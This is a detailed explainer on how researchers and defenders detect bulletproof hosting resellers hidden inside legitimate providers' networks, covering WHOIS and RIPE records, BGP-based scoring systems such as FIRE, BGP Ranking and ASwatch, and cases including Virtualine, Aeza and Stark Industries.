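# Detecting bulletproof hosting resellers inside legitimate provider networks

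## What is a bulletproof hosting reseller, and why is it hard to see?

Bulletproof hosting is a criminal service in which an operator rents out servers, knowingly tolerates abuse on them and helps customers stay online despite complaints. Customers use the servers to host phishing pages, send orders to infected computers, and run the sites where ransomware gangs negotiate with victims. An ordinary hosting company disconnects these customers once complaints pile up, but a bulletproof host ignores the complaints or moves the customer to a new address, and charges for doing so. Around 2016, Alrwais, Liao and colleagues found in *Under the Shadow of Sunshine* that a small server for pirated films or dubious investment schemes cost about $10 a month on this market, while one for running a botnet (a network of infected computers) averaged $250.

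A bulletproof hosting reseller does not need to own the equipment it uses. It rents servers and IP addresses from an upstream provider, which is an ordinary hosting company, data centre or cloud, and rents them to its own customers. Many providers welcome resellers and give them bulk discounts, and most resellers are honest one-person hosting businesses. The provider may not know that one of its resellers sells bulletproof hosting. To outsiders, that reseller's servers look like a small, ordinary part of the provider's network, among thousands of harmless customers.

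### One address, from registry to customer

The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA) gives large blocks of internet addresses to five regional registries, including ARIN in North America and RIPE NCC in Europe. The registries allocate smaller blocks to internet and hosting companies, which can split them and assign the pieces to customers. A customer who is a reseller then rents the addresses to others.

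In May 2016, the address 198.46.154.90 belonged to a block of eight that ColoCrossing, an American hosting company, had assigned to a new reseller. The reseller was the research team of Alrwais and colleagues, trading under a false name. Network engineers write the block as 198.46.154.88/29. A contiguous range like this is called a prefix, and the number after the slash gives its size. An IPv4 address has 32 binary digits. A /29 fixes the first 29, and the remaining three allow eight combinations, here the addresses ending in 88 to 95. A /28 holds 16 addresses and a /24 holds 256. This /29 is a sub-allocation because it lies inside a larger registered block.

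The system that routes traffic to 198.46.154.90 works at a much coarser scale. The internet consists of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network or group of networks under one routing policy, and each with a number. ColoCrossing's is AS36352. ASes use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which prefixes they can reach. Most ignore announcements of anything smaller than a /24, so a larger announcement by the provider normally covers a reseller's eight addresses, and the reseller does not appear in the routing system.

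It does exist in WHOIS, the public registration records kept by the regional registries. The entry for the example block gives the range, a registration date of 2 May 2016, the origin AS 36352 and a code, SERVI-139, for the organisation that received it. An outsider who looks up 198.46.154.90 can therefore learn that someone other than ColoCrossing is using it. But providers decide whether to record their resellers. The same research team rented a second block from another provider, Voxility, which created a new organisation entry with identical details instead of reusing the first, so the same reseller was recorded as two organisations.

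WHOIS lists the tenant's name but not what the tenant does. To find that out, investigators use the domain name system (DNS), which translates domain names into numeric IP addresses. If a phisher points a fake bank domain at 198.46.154.90 for three days and then leaves, a DNS lookup the following week shows nothing. Passive DNS, a stored history of lookups observed by sensors around the internet, still has a record linking the domain to the address, with the dates the link was first and last seen.

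Victims and security firms meanwhile report the address, and it lands on a blocklist, a published list of addresses, prefixes or domains that its compilers judge malicious. The reseller is hard to block because it sits inside a legitimate network. Blocking only 198.46.154.90 lets the phisher move to 198.46.154.91, while blocking all of AS36352 cuts off every honest customer of ColoCrossing. The right block is the /29, but somebody first has to notice that its eight addresses share a tenant and that the tenant is the problem. In 2016 Alrwais and colleagues knew of only one blocklist that worked at this level, the Edrop list of Spamhaus, a nonprofit organisation that tracks spam and malware. Spamhaus staff compiled it by hand, and the researchers saw 101 prefixes on it over nine months.

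### Why operators gave up their own networks

The older kind of bulletproof host ran its own network instead of hiding inside someone else's. Arnold (2025) calls such hosts monolithic in *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, written for Spamhaus, and describes one in the Netherlands that still operates. Its key personnel own the data centre and the hardware, and they run the data centre day to day. Their IP addresses came directly from RIPE NCC and hardly ever change, and they buy connectivity from several of the largest carriers.

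This independence makes a host easy to block, because defenders lose almost nothing by blocking a network where nearly everything is malicious. Spamhaus's *Bulletproof hosting*, an article from around the end of 2019, lists several other problems these operators had faced. Carriers did not want to be known for routing their traffic. Many internet providers also checked Spamhaus's "Don't Route Or Peer" list before agreeing to carry a new network, so listed operators struggled to get connected. Authorities had taken several well-known hosts offline, including MaxiDed. Owning a building full of servers had become a liability, because the owner could not move it when the police began to investigate.

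Renting servers avoids most of these problems. The same Spamhaus article describes an operation that rented virtual private servers (shares of a physical machine that each behave like a whole one) from dozens of cheap legitimate companies, most of them Russian, under stolen or invented identities. The rented servers held nothing of value and passed traffic along a chain of relays to the real server. Providers typically shut a rented server down within hours or days, and the operator then pointed the customer's domain name at another. Each domain resolved to three or four servers at once, so losing one made almost no difference. Of the 4,117 botnet control servers that Spamhaus identified between September and late December 2019, this operation hosted 3,620, about 88%.

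Arnold's second Dutch example went further and split the business among separate parties. A disposable American shell company with anonymous directors fronted it. Its servers were in someone else's data centre, whose operator also resold it connectivity. Its addresses came from several IP leasing brokers, which rent out address space without connectivity. An investigator who complains to such an operation gets passed from the data centre to its tenant, then to the owner of the servers, and then to a customer who has left only an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. Arnold says most of the active bulletproof hosts that Spamhaus tracks now work this way.

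The drawback of renting is that a tenant can be evicted. Alrwais and colleagues point out that a rented service is not truly bulletproof, because it eventually has to move its customers. Of Arnold's two Dutch hosts, the rented one has since closed. But operators can now move cheaply, and they lose little from any single eviction.

A reseller is harder to detect when its rented servers are scattered. Investigators can find a registered /29, but an operator who rents single virtual servers from different providers leaves no such block of addresses. *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), by Intel 471, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes a recent case in which the veteran operator known as yalishanda served 2,240 customer domains through 179 addresses at 19 hosting companies. One of those companies accounted for 29 of the servers, while some of the others had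 rented out only one. From outside, a single bad server among a provider's thousands looks the same whether a bulletproof host rents it or it belongs to a legitimate customer who has been hacked.

### How much abuse sat in rented blocks

Alrwais and colleagues were the first to try to measure the shift. They took 30,000 addresses that a commercial blocklist had flagged between 10 and 12 July 2016 and looked up each one in the WHOIS records of 12 July. They also checked which addresses lay in known bulletproof networks, using BGP Ranking, a public service that scores each AS by the blocklisted addresses inside it. They counted an AS as bulletproof if its score was at least as bad as the average of the hundred worst.

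Only 50 of the 30,000 addresses, or 0.17%, were in such networks. Sub-allocations held 80.3%, and the providers' own directly allocated blocks held the remaining 19.7%. The providers' clients managed 43% of the sub-allocations. If that 43% is read as a share of addresses, clients managed roughly 35% of the whole list. The team then repeated the analysis with 95 prefixes from Spamhaus's manually compiled list, which corresponded to 164 blocks in WHOIS. All 164 were inside legitimate providers' networks, and clients managed 73.7% of them.

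The 0.17% figure is the easiest to over-read because it depends on a strict threshold. A network counted as legitimate, however bad it was, unless its score reached the average of the worst hundred. No more than about a hundred of the roughly 42,000 networks in BGP Ranking could score that high. Still, the threshold would have to be wildly wrong for the true share to be anywhere near a majority, and a defender who blocked every AS above it would have stopped almost none of that week's listed addresses.

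The 80.3% figure needs careful reading because this study counts any registered block inside a larger registered block as a sub-allocation, which includes many ordinary business customers. The researchers do not report what share of all addresses lie in sub-allocations, so their result cannot show whether such blocks are worse than average or merely common. A blocklisted address may also belong to an innocent owner whose machine was hacked. The 43% figure may be too low, since it includes only blocks whose WHOIS entry lists contact details different from the provider's and so misses any reseller the provider never recorded. The Spamhaus prefixes are better evidence on this point because Spamhaus had already judged that criminals controlled them. The clients' share was much higher in that set, but the set is small and hand-picked.

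### What a reseller had to prove

The same team became resellers themselves to find out how hard it was. They registered a domain anonymously, subscribed to $15-a-month software that handles billing and customer accounts for small hosting firms, and invented a person with a false name and address and a working Google phone number. They then used this identity to apply to the reseller programmes of ColoCrossing and Voxility.

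ColoCrossing and Voxility both accepted them within days. One company checked the phone number with a text message, and the other asked for a call with a representative, which was mostly a sales pitch. ColoCrossing charged $79 a month for a server in the United States with a /29, as in the running example, and Voxility charged $215 a month for a server in Europe with a /28. Neither company uncovered the false identity.

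Two ten-year-old purchases from two lower-end companies can't represent a whole industry, but they show how low the entry price was compared with the $250 a month charged for a single botnet server. The criminals were sometimes pickier about their customers. One Russian bulletproof host asked the researchers how they had heard of the service and why they spoke no Russian, then returned their bitcoin and refused the sale.

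### The pattern in 2025 and 2026

*Bulletproof Defense* (2025), joint guidance from nine agencies in six countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), says that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell infrastructure they have leased or stolen from legitimate providers, who may not know it. The agencies advise against blocking whole networks by default because the malicious part is often a small fraction of each autonomous system (AS), and because an operator with its own AS can get a new AS number from a registry within two to five business days and move its addresses over.

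On 27 October 2026, American prosecutors announced that they had seized virtualine.net, the website of a Russian-speaking host called Virtualine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026), the business also traded as Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech. It advertised on criminal forums for "all illegal/black hat activities". The advertised exceptions were terrorism and child abuse material, but Virtualine kept a forum that sold sexual images of minors online despite repeated notices from police in three countries. In March 2026 it began selling an "additional protection plan". If police sent an official request about a customer, Virtualine would move that customer's server to "another shell company not affiliated with Virtualine" and switch it back on.

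According to TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis firm that tracks dozens of bulletproof hosts, Virtualine had received more money from illicit sources in 2026 by late October than any other host it tracks. This was almost a fifth of the illicit total, although Virtualine was not among the largest hosts by total payments received (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*).

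Outsiders had already mapped much of Virtualine's network. *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH*, a November 2025 study by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, traced at least fourteen prefixes that Virtualine leased. Various local address holders were listed as the registrants, and a Kentucky company, Railnet LLC, announced the prefixes to the internet. About 95% of Railnet's prefixes reached the rest of the internet through one German carrier, aurologic. So Virtualine was a hybrid that leased its address space like a reseller but used it behind small front-company networks instead of inside a big provider's AS.

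Some of the names on those networks were stolen. In April 2025 somebody used a forged agreement to register an AS in the name of metaspinner net, a real software company in Hamburg. Recorded Future judged that people close to Virtualine were probably behind it. By October the network's twelve prefixes had drawn attention for the malware on them, and on the 16th all twelve were transferred in the registry to "Lanedo Datacenter", an entity created the same day. Lanedo was also the name of a real German software firm. A year later the prosecutors included Lanedo in their list of Virtualine's trading names, which is good support for an attribution the analysts had made without inside access.

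The seizure took down the website that advertised the service. Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*, notes that the Justice Department named no operators and announced no charges. TRM Labs cautioned that losing a domain does not show that the operator has stopped work or that customers have lost their servers. Intel 471 had seen this a few months earlier with the operator yalishanda, who vanished from the forums in April 2026 amid a criminal case in Moscow. In June, 1,156 of the 2,240 customer domains were still running on yalishanda's known servers.

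### An address, a block or an operator

Detecting bulletproof hosting can mean finding a malicious address, a badly run block of addresses, or a knowingly complicit operator. A malicious address is the simplest to identify. If 198.46.154.90 serves a phishing page, that shows what one machine did on one day, and its owner may have been hacked. In a badly run block, many of the eight addresses are used for abuse month after month, and complaints change nothing. That points to the tenant, but the pattern looks the same whether the tenant is lazy, overworked or criminal. A knowingly complicit operator is the hardest to establish, because that requires evidence of what the operator knew.

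Definitions differ on whether a bulletproof hosting provider must intend to serve criminals. CISA and its partners reserve the term for providers who "knowingly and intentionally" lease to cybercriminals, while Spamhaus also includes those who tacitly decline to disconnect them. Aurologic falls between these definitions. It continued to carry several networks that analysts regard as criminal, and Recorded Future could not determine whether this was negligence or complicity. Aurologic's chief executive denies that the company has a history of bulletproof hosting and says it acts on abuse reports as the law requires.

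A company's behaviour under pressure helps to tell the cases apart. Arnold (2026), in *Bulletproof Hosting*, reports that when Spamhaus lists a legitimate company's addresses, the company responds quickly and credibly explains what went wrong and how it has fixed it. Rogue address brokers stall, or answer only once the bad customer has left. Some lease the listed block to a new, unsuspecting tenant in the hope that Spamhaus will then have to lift the listing. The block then still has its bad record although its new users are innocent, so even a correct judgement about a block can be out of date within days. The published evidence that Virtualine knew about the abuse consists of its own forum posts and its conduct after the notices arrived, neither of which a count of malicious addresses could have revealed.

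Three numbers measure how well a method works, whatever it is meant to detect. Recall is the share of malicious blocks that the method flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless blocks that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged blocks that are malicious. When few blocks are malicious, a method can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision. If 100 of 10,000 blocks are malicious, a method that flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. But only 90 of the 189 flagged blocks are malicious, so its precision is 48%, and a provider that evicted every flagged tenant would remove more honest customers than criminals. All three numbers also depend on what the testers counted as malicious. If they counted any block with persistent malware on it, a high score is little evidence that the tenants of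 flagged blocks knew about the malware.

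## Can routing and abuse scores for a whole network expose a reseller?

Routing and abuse scores for a whole autonomous system (AS) largely miss a reseller inside someone else's network. ASes are the easiest thing to score because public routing data shows which AS announces an address, and there are few enough ASes to rank them all. *Sweeping the IP space* (2014) counted more than 46,000 ASes, compared with more than 520,000 prefixes in the routing system. Researchers have scored ASes by the abuse on their addresses and by how they connect to the rest of the internet, but they were looking for bulletproof hosts that ran their own networks.

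### Counting servers that stay up

A plain count of bad addresses mostly picks out big networks with many hacked customers. In 2009 Stone-Gross, Kruegel and colleagues tried to avoid this with *FIRE*, a system that looked for malicious servers that stayed online. They wanted to find networks that criminals controlled, or that knowingly profited from criminals, but they accepted that proving such ties would take a police investigation. They instead looked for something they could measure, which was a large amount of malicious activity that continued for a long time regardless of complaints.

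Each day FIRE produced three lists of addresses, the first of which covered botnet control servers. The team ran malware samples in a virtual machine, noted which servers the samples contacted, and kept reconnecting to those servers to see whether they were still active. Some botnets received commands through chat channels, which could reopen after administrators had removed the botnet's owner, so FIRE joined the channels and checked for bot commands.

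The second list contained servers that supply malware to hacked websites. The team visited suspicious pages with deliberately unpatched Windows machines and recorded where any malware came from. They counted only separate download servers and ignored websites that hosted the malware themselves, because those sites were often victims too. The third list contained phishing pages from PhishTank, a community-run database, and FIRE revisited each page once a day.

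FIRE then dropped short-lived servers, counting phishing servers only if they lasted at least three days and botnet servers only if they lasted at least four. The team chose these thresholds by raising them a day at a time until the ranking of networks stabilized. It set no threshold for download servers because they rarely went down quickly. Of the 1,161 that the team had monitored since August 2008, 92 had been online for more than 60 days.

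The last step was to add up each network's addresses on the three lists and shrink the total according to the network's size:

score = (n₁ + n₂ + n₃) × 2^(−s/4)

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the counts from the three lists, and s is the number of /20 blocks that the AS announces. A /20 holds 4,096 addresses, so each additional 16,384 addresses halves the score. The correction worked as the team intended, since Cogent, a very large carrier, was among the ten worst networks on another organisation's botnet list but only 148th on FIRE's.

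On 1 June 2009, FIRE scored 417 ASes that had at least one persistent bad address. GigeNET, an American host, ranked first with a score of 42.4. Stone-Gross and colleagues had no list of truly rogue networks to test against, so they checked their top ten against other sources, including Google's list of networks with malware servers and security researchers' blogs. They found supporting evidence for all ten. This shows that others had also seen abuse on those networks, but not that the companies were complicit. LeaseWeb, ranked seventh, and OVH, ranked tenth, are commercial hosting companies with many ordinary customers. Bad tenants could have produced their scores, but FIRE did not indicate which tenants were responsible.

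### Dividing by size

BGP Ranking, run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre CIRCL, covers more ground and checks less. It never visits a server. Every day it collects public blocklists, and its operator gives each list a weight, since some are better than others. Wagner, François and colleagues (2013), in *ASMATRA*, set out the calculation. For each AS, BGP Ranking counts the addresses on each list, multiplies each count by the list's weight and adds up the results. It divides that total by the number of addresses the AS announces, then adds 1:

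score = 1 + (weighted listings ÷ addresses announced)

An AS with no listed addresses scores exactly 1. In a sample that Wagner and colleagues printed, AS6661 ranked 4,379th out of 52,883 networks with a score of 1.0000179, so more than nine-tenths of all networks scored between 1 and 1.00002. A few very bad networks scored far higher, up to 3.078. They were probably small, because even a network with only 256 addresses would need 532 weighted listings to reach the top score. That is about two per address, which is possible because the same address can be on several lists.

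### How a large provider dilutes a bad block

Suppose 200 of a provider's 100,000 addresses, or 0.2%, are abusive. The provider then rents one of its clean /24 blocks to a reseller, who puts phishing pages and botnet servers on 128 of the 256 addresses. Half the block is now abusive, but the provider's total has risen only to 328, or about 0.33%.

The table below shows both scores for this invented case, assuming that every abusive address stays up long enough for FIRE to count it and appears on a single list with a weight of 1.

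| | Provider before | Provider after | The /24 as a separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive share | 0.20% | 0.33% | 50% |
| BGP Ranking score | 1.0020 | 1.0033 | 1.50 |
| FIRE score | 2.9 | 4.8 | 127 |

As a separate network, the reseller's block would have scored three times as high as GigeNET, the worst network on FIRE's list in June 2009. Within the provider's network, the block is barely noticeable. Even with the reseller included, the provider would have scored below 10.6, the score of the tenth-worst network on the list.

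An analyst who tracked this provider over time would still see abuse jump by 64%. But hackers could cause the same jump by exploiting a flaw in popular web software to compromise 128 honest customers, and the analyst could not tell the two cases apart from a network-wide total. The jump also shrinks as the provider grows. With a million addresses and the same background rate, the reseller would raise the abusive share from 0.2% to just 0.213%.

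FIRE's size correction is even harsher. Taken literally, the formula divides the count for a provider with a million addresses by about 2^61, so the result is close to zero whatever the provider hosts. LeaseWeb and OVH still made the 2009 list, so either they announced fairly little address space at the time or the correction actually applied was milder than the published formula.

A careful reseller could also exploit the persistence filter by moving every phishing page to a new address after two days. This would keep them all off FIRE's list, even if half the block hosted phishing for a year.

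Dilution helps explain why Alrwais and colleagues found only 0.17% of blocklisted addresses in the networks with the worst BGP Ranking scores. Scoring the /24 by itself would remove the dilution, but that requires knowing where the reseller's block begins and ends. A network's overall reputation can still be a useful feature among several in a classifier that judges individual blocks.

### Watching routes instead of abuse

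The thesis abstract in Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Maria Konte* (2015) describes other weaknesses of abuse counts. The counts don't show whether a network is malicious or is a legitimate one that criminals abuse. They also require someone to observe malicious activity directly from many vantage points over a long period, so detection comes late.

Konte and Feamster (2011) studied BGP announcements instead of abuse. In *Wide-area routing dynamics of malicious networks*, they found that malicious networks announced prefixes for short periods, with long gaps in between, more consistently than legitimate networks did. Over longer timescales, malicious networks also connected to more carriers and changed them more often. In *Re-wiring activity of malicious networks*, Konte and Feamster (2012) recounted the well-known case of Atrivo, an American host that carriers dropped one after another until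 it lost its connection altogether.

*ASwatch* (Konte, Perdisci and Feamster, 2015) describes a classifier based on these habits. Some of its features measure how often an AS gains or loses a carrier. An ordinary hosting company has little reason to keep switching carriers, while a host that ignores complaints may have to find a new one each time its current carrier drops it.

Other features measure how long routes last. An ordinary network announces its address space continuously. If an operator announces a prefix only while a criminal campaign is using it, the prefix appears briefly in the routing record, disappears, and may later reappear.

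The remaining features describe whether the AS announces a few large address blocks or many small fragments, and whether it rotates through them. An operator who rotates can keep clean prefixes in reserve and switch to them once the old ones are blocklisted.

Training the classifier required examples of both kinds of network. Few ASes had a public reputation as dedicated criminal hosts, so the labelled set of malicious ones was small. A learning algorithm found which combinations of features in the routing histories separated the two groups. The resulting model can score an AS outside the training set without any information about what is on its servers.

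### What a 93% detection rate is worth

ASwatch detected up to 93% of the known malicious ASes, with a false positive rate of 5%. There were only a few dozen malicious examples, so one more miss would lower the detection rate by two or three percentage points. These networks had also already been caught, and a less conspicuous host might behave differently.

A false positive rate of 5% is high for a system that scores the whole internet. Suppose that 100 of 46,000 ASes are bulletproof hosts. ASwatch at its best would find 93 of them and also flag 2,295 harmless networks, so only about 4% of the flagged networks would be malicious. Konte and colleagues presented the system as a complement to existing defences that use other evidence, such as spam filters. It makes sense in that role, but it should not be the only basis for disconnecting a network.

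The same researchers compared ASwatch with BGP Ranking, CIRCL's system, over nearly three years. ASwatch found about 72% of the malicious ASes observable in that time, and BGP Ranking found about 34%. CIRCL repeated these figures in a press release, *BGP Ranking used as key evaluation reference in an international academic paper*. BGP Ranking's detection rate depends on how far down its ranked list the tester sets the cutoff. For a defender who wants to run ASwatch for years, 72% is probably a better guide than 93%.

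Even a host with its own network can escape this kind of detection if its carriers never change. CyberBunker operated from a former NATO bunker in Germany from 2013 until police raided it in September 2019. In *CyberBunker 2.0*, Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld (2021) identified three of its prefixes and searched archived routing tables for any change in the carriers behind them. They found none in more than six years of snapshots, taken every eight hours from five collection points around the world.

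Kopp and colleagues looked only for carrier changes and did not run ASwatch itself, whose other features might have detected something. Still, carrier changes have the clearest link to a host's misconduct, because complaints can cause them directly, and that signal was missing here. Samples of CyberBunker's traffic did look strange, because they showed it scanning tens of thousands of other networks for a weakness in remote-login software. But those samples came from a major carrier and an internet exchange, and most outsiders cannot get them.

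### A reseller has no routes of its own

All of ASwatch's features describe an AS, and an ordinary reseller does not have one. In the ColoCrossing example, the provider's announcement does not change when the reseller arrives or leaves.

Running ASwatch on ColoCrossing's AS36352 would measure how stable ColoCrossing's carriers are and how it announces its own prefixes. If the company is stable, it will look stable no matter who rents its servers. The reseller may be moving customers between rented machines every few days, but those moves happen in DNS records and customer accounts and don't appear in BGP.

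Leased address space is an intermediate case. A reseller who leases a /24 from a broker can ask the provider to announce it, and an observer can then see that the block has moved to a different AS. But the new AS identifies only the provider, and honest customers lease and move address blocks too.

Most later work on routing classifiers has targeted other offenders. *Profiling BGP Serial Hijackers* (2019) used five years of announcements to find networks that repeatedly announce address space belonging to others, and flagged about 900 ASes with similar behaviour. *The Surprising Effectiveness of LLMs in BGP Security* (2026) applies language models to routing incidents and anomalies. Unlike a hijacker, a provider has the right to announce the addresses it rents to a reseller, so its announcements contain no anomaly to detect.

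### When operators return to the routing table

Routing signals become available again when an operator registers small networks and buys connections for them from ordinary carriers. The best-documented recent case is Aeza Group, a Russian hosting company. The US Treasury sanctioned it in mid-2025 for supplying servers to ransomware gangs, drug markets and disinformation campaigns, according to ITPro's *A major ransomware hosting provider just got hit US with sanctions*.

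Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that investigates online disinformation, had already identified Aeza as central to the infrastructure behind Doppelganger, a Russian disinformation campaign that ran largely from European data centres. Qurium's *Disinformation, Malware and Drugs* describes close ties between Aeza and at least a dozen Russian bulletproof hosts, and mentions several "volatile entities" that existed to operate such hosts. After Qurium and the German newsroom CORRECTIV published their findings, several carriers cut off the networks they had exposed. ASwatch is designed to detect forced changes of carrier, but in this case the investigators had found the networks first.

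The sanctions set off another round of changes. Analysts at the security company Silent Push noticed a new network, AS211522, which had received its number on 10 July 2025 and already held more than 2,100 addresses, an unusually fast start. Routing records showed that this network and Aeza's earlier one had both announced the prefix 83.147.192.0/24. That is good evidence of a connection, but Silent Push did not determine whether Aeza had simply changed its name. Qurium told journalists, in a statement published by VSquare, that infrastructure passes to new legal entities within days whenever the Treasury issues sanctions.

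Such moves leave many traces in BGP, but ASwatch is poorly suited to detecting them because it evaluates each AS separately. A three-week-old network has hardly any history of carrier changes or short-lived routes. By the time it has built one up, the operator may have moved the addresses to another AS with a clean record. An analyst who tracks the prefixes instead can see a succession of ASes announce the same blocks.

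The carriers may also stay the same while the companies behind the networks change. Qurium named the German carrier aurologic as one of the companies that kept Aeza online, and Recorded Future noted public criticism of aurologic for its continuing connection to Aeza International, which is under US sanctions. *Sanctioned, Still Connected*, Qurium's 2026 follow-up, describes how Aeza's supply chain survived. If one carrier tolerates a network for years, as CyberBunker's carriers did, the network never has to make the carrier changes that would expose it.

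Another option is to score the carriers. Wagner and colleagues designed *ASMATRA* to find networks that host little malware themselves but connect the networks that do. Their example was the Russian Business Network, a criminal host of the 2000s that reached the internet through a carrier called SBTtelecom. The method starts with each AS's BGP Ranking score and passes part of it to neighbouring ASes. It repeats this until the totals settle, as Google's PageRank does with links between web pages, so a carrier with several bad neighbours gets a high total.

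Busy legitimate carriers collect high totals as well, so the method also corrects for the number of neighbours. In a small worked example, an ordinary carrier starts with 2.73 and a carrier for malware hosts with 2.6. After the correction they score 0.68 and 1.3, so the malware hosts' carrier correctly ranks higher. But the dilution problem recurs at the carrier level, because a large carrier with hundreds of ordinary customers and a few criminal ones would look harmless. Wagner and colleagues advised using the scores to guide manual investigation and thought automatic disconnection too extreme.

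A manual investigation usually has to go beyond routing data to work out who is behind a network, as with Stark Industries, a host whose owners the European Union sanctioned in 2025. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025), news reports of the plan gave the owners, the Neculiti brothers, about 12 days' warning. The business took a new name under a Dutch company, WorkTitans BV, which had its own AS. Much of the address space went to a new Moldovan company, PQ Hosting Plus. That company was tied to the brothers by a phone number it shared with their original firm, PQ Hosting.

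## What do WHOIS and RIPE records show about who uses an address block?

WHOIS is the main public source for the boundaries of a reseller's block. *WHEREIS* (Beverly, Phokeer and Gasser, 2026) reports that the five regional registries held more than 8.2 million IPv4 records in October 2024. At ARIN, RIPE NCC and APNIC (the Asia-Pacific registry), nearly 90% of the records described blocks of 128 addresses or fewer, which are too small to appear in the routing system by themselves.

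### Reading a record

RIPE NCC keeps the records for Europe, the Middle East and Central Asia in the RIPE Database. An invented entry for eight addresses that a provider has rented to a reseller called Northpier might look like this:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| inetnum | 192.0.2.88 - 192.0.2.95 | First and last address |
| netname | NORTHPIER-NET | A label the provider chooses |
| org | ORG-NP12-RIPE | Key to the organisation's own record |
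| admin-c, tech-c | NP345-RIPE | Keys to the administrative and technical contacts |
| status | ASSIGNED PA | The block's place in the hierarchy |
| mnt-by | EXAMPLEHOST-MNT | The account that can edit the entry |
| created | 2025-03-04 | Date of the first entry |
| last-modified | 2025-09-18 | Date of the latest edit |

The organisation and contact fields contain keys instead of names. Looking up ORG-NP12-RIPE in the same database returns a record with the company's name, postal address and email. The maintainer field, mnt-by, shows who controls the entry. Here the provider is the maintainer, so Northpier cannot change its own record. An unfamiliar maintainer may be a broker or a customer that manages its own entries.

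The organisation's record usually contains the abuse contact, a key that leads to a mailbox for complaints. If the tenant's entry has none, lookup tools return the contact for the next larger block, which is normally the provider's. Alrwais and colleagues found that many cheaper providers largely left complaints to their resellers. A phishing victim's complaint to the listed mailbox may therefore go to the bulletproof host.

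The database adds both dates automatically. They show when somebody edited the entry, which need not be when the customer arrived.

RIPE (2024), the current IPv4 policy, defines the values of the status field. RIPE is the open community of network operators that writes the rules, and RIPE NCC is the organisation that applies them. RIPE NCC gives address space to its members, known as local internet registries (LIRs), which are mostly internet and hosting companies. A member's own block normally has the status ALLOCATED PA. "PA" (provider aggregatable) means that customers must give the addresses back when they change provider. ASSIGNED PA marks part of a block for one customer's use, while SUB-ALLOCATED PA marks part of a block for a smaller operator that will assign addresses to its own customers. Alrwais and colleagues counted both as sub-allocations.

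The other registries keep similar information in different forms. LACNIC, the Latin American registry, puts the owner in the block's own entry rather than in a separate organisation record. ARIN has organisation records and also shorter customer records, which contain only a name and postal address. One ARIN entry that Beverly and colleagues reprint assigns a /24 to Web Omega do Brasil and gives a street address in Goiânia, but no email address that an investigator could compare with other records.

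### From ranges to a tree

Nobody requires providers to set the status field correctly, so it isn't enough to identify sub-allocations reliably. When Alrwais and colleagues collected their data in 2015 and 2016, ARIN was the only registry whose bulk download included the larger block each record belonged to. They ignored the labels and worked out the hierarchy from the address ranges.

*Sublet Your Subnet* (Du, Fontugne and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GCI Network, which holds 213.210.0.0/18, the addresses from 213.210.0.0 to 213.210.63.255. The RIPE Database also contains entries for 213.210.2.0/23 and 213.210.33.0/24. A program builds the tree by assigning each block to the smallest other registered block that completely contains it, called its parent. Both of the smaller GCI blocks fit inside the /18, so they become its children.

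A block with a parent is a sub-allocation, and a block with no children is a leaf. If someone later registered a /28 inside the /24, the /28 would become the leaf and the /24 an intermediate layer. Leaves are useful for finding a reseller because measuring a larger block mixes several customers together.

The method finds a sub-allocation only if a smaller record is nested inside a larger one. Under current RIPE policy, a member can use a single record with the status ALLOCATED-ASSIGNED PA to declare that one customer uses its whole allocation. The program would not count that customer's block as a sub-allocation, because it has no nested record.

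### Inferring the owner

A nested block may still belong to the provider, which might have registered it for its own servers. To identify blocks with their own owners, Alrwais and colleagues collected every name, email address, email domain, street address and phone number in a block's record and in the organisation and contact records linked to it. They then deleted everything that also appeared in the details of any parent block. If an email address, an organisation or a named person remained, they treated the block as having its own owner. Otherwise they assumed that the provider managed it.

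In the Northpier example, the technical contact might be the provider's own engineer. The program deletes the engineer's details because they also appear on the provider's larger block. Northpier's name and email remain, so the program treats Northpier as the owner. If only a phone number had remained, the program would have treated the provider as the owner.

The program then merged owners that were probably the same business. It joined two owners if they shared an email address, email domain, organisation name or organisation key. For Gmail and similar services, an email match required the full address. The team also dropped the most common 5% of email addresses, because many belonged to providers' account managers.

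Merging would combine the researchers' own two reseller entries from ColoCrossing and Voxility. But it would fail if a reseller set up a new company name, domain and mailbox for each provider.

The table shows how many sub-allocations had an owner by this test on an average day.

| Registry | Sub-allocations | With their own owner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPE NCC | 4 million | 2.2 million | 55% |
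| ARIN | 2.9 million | 2.8 million | 97% |
| APNIC | 928,000 | 462,000 | 50% |
| LACNIC | 364,000 | 357,000 | 98% |
| AFRINIC (Africa) | 86,000 | 21,000 | 24% |

Overall, about 71% of sub-allocations had their own owner, close to the 73.7% the researchers found among blocks Spamhaus had listed as criminal. The comparison is rough, because the listed blocks may have come mostly from RIPE NCC's region, where the usual share is lower. Even so, millions of ordinary customers have their own entries, so having one is not a sign of guilt.

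The listed owner may be a subsidiary of the provider rather than an independent customer. Alrwais and colleagues found providers, including ColoCrossing, that had created many subsidiaries and passed blocks between them. The contact details in a subsidiary's record differ from the parent's, although the same business is behind both.

### What providers have to record

RIPE's policy requires members to register every assignment and keep contact information correct at all times, and it treats unregistered assignments as invalid. In practice, registration is much looser. In August 2023, 10,052 members held 19,221 allocations with no assignments recorded inside them, according to the policy proposal RIPE (2023). The number of such allocations had grown by 18.4% since May 2021. Other members registered addresses individually, and the database contained 546,402 single-address assignments.

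The older policy exempted addresses that only connected a customer to its provider. Some cloud companies applied this exemption to the virtual machines they rented out, which broke the rules but saved them from making a huge number of small entries that would soon be out of date.

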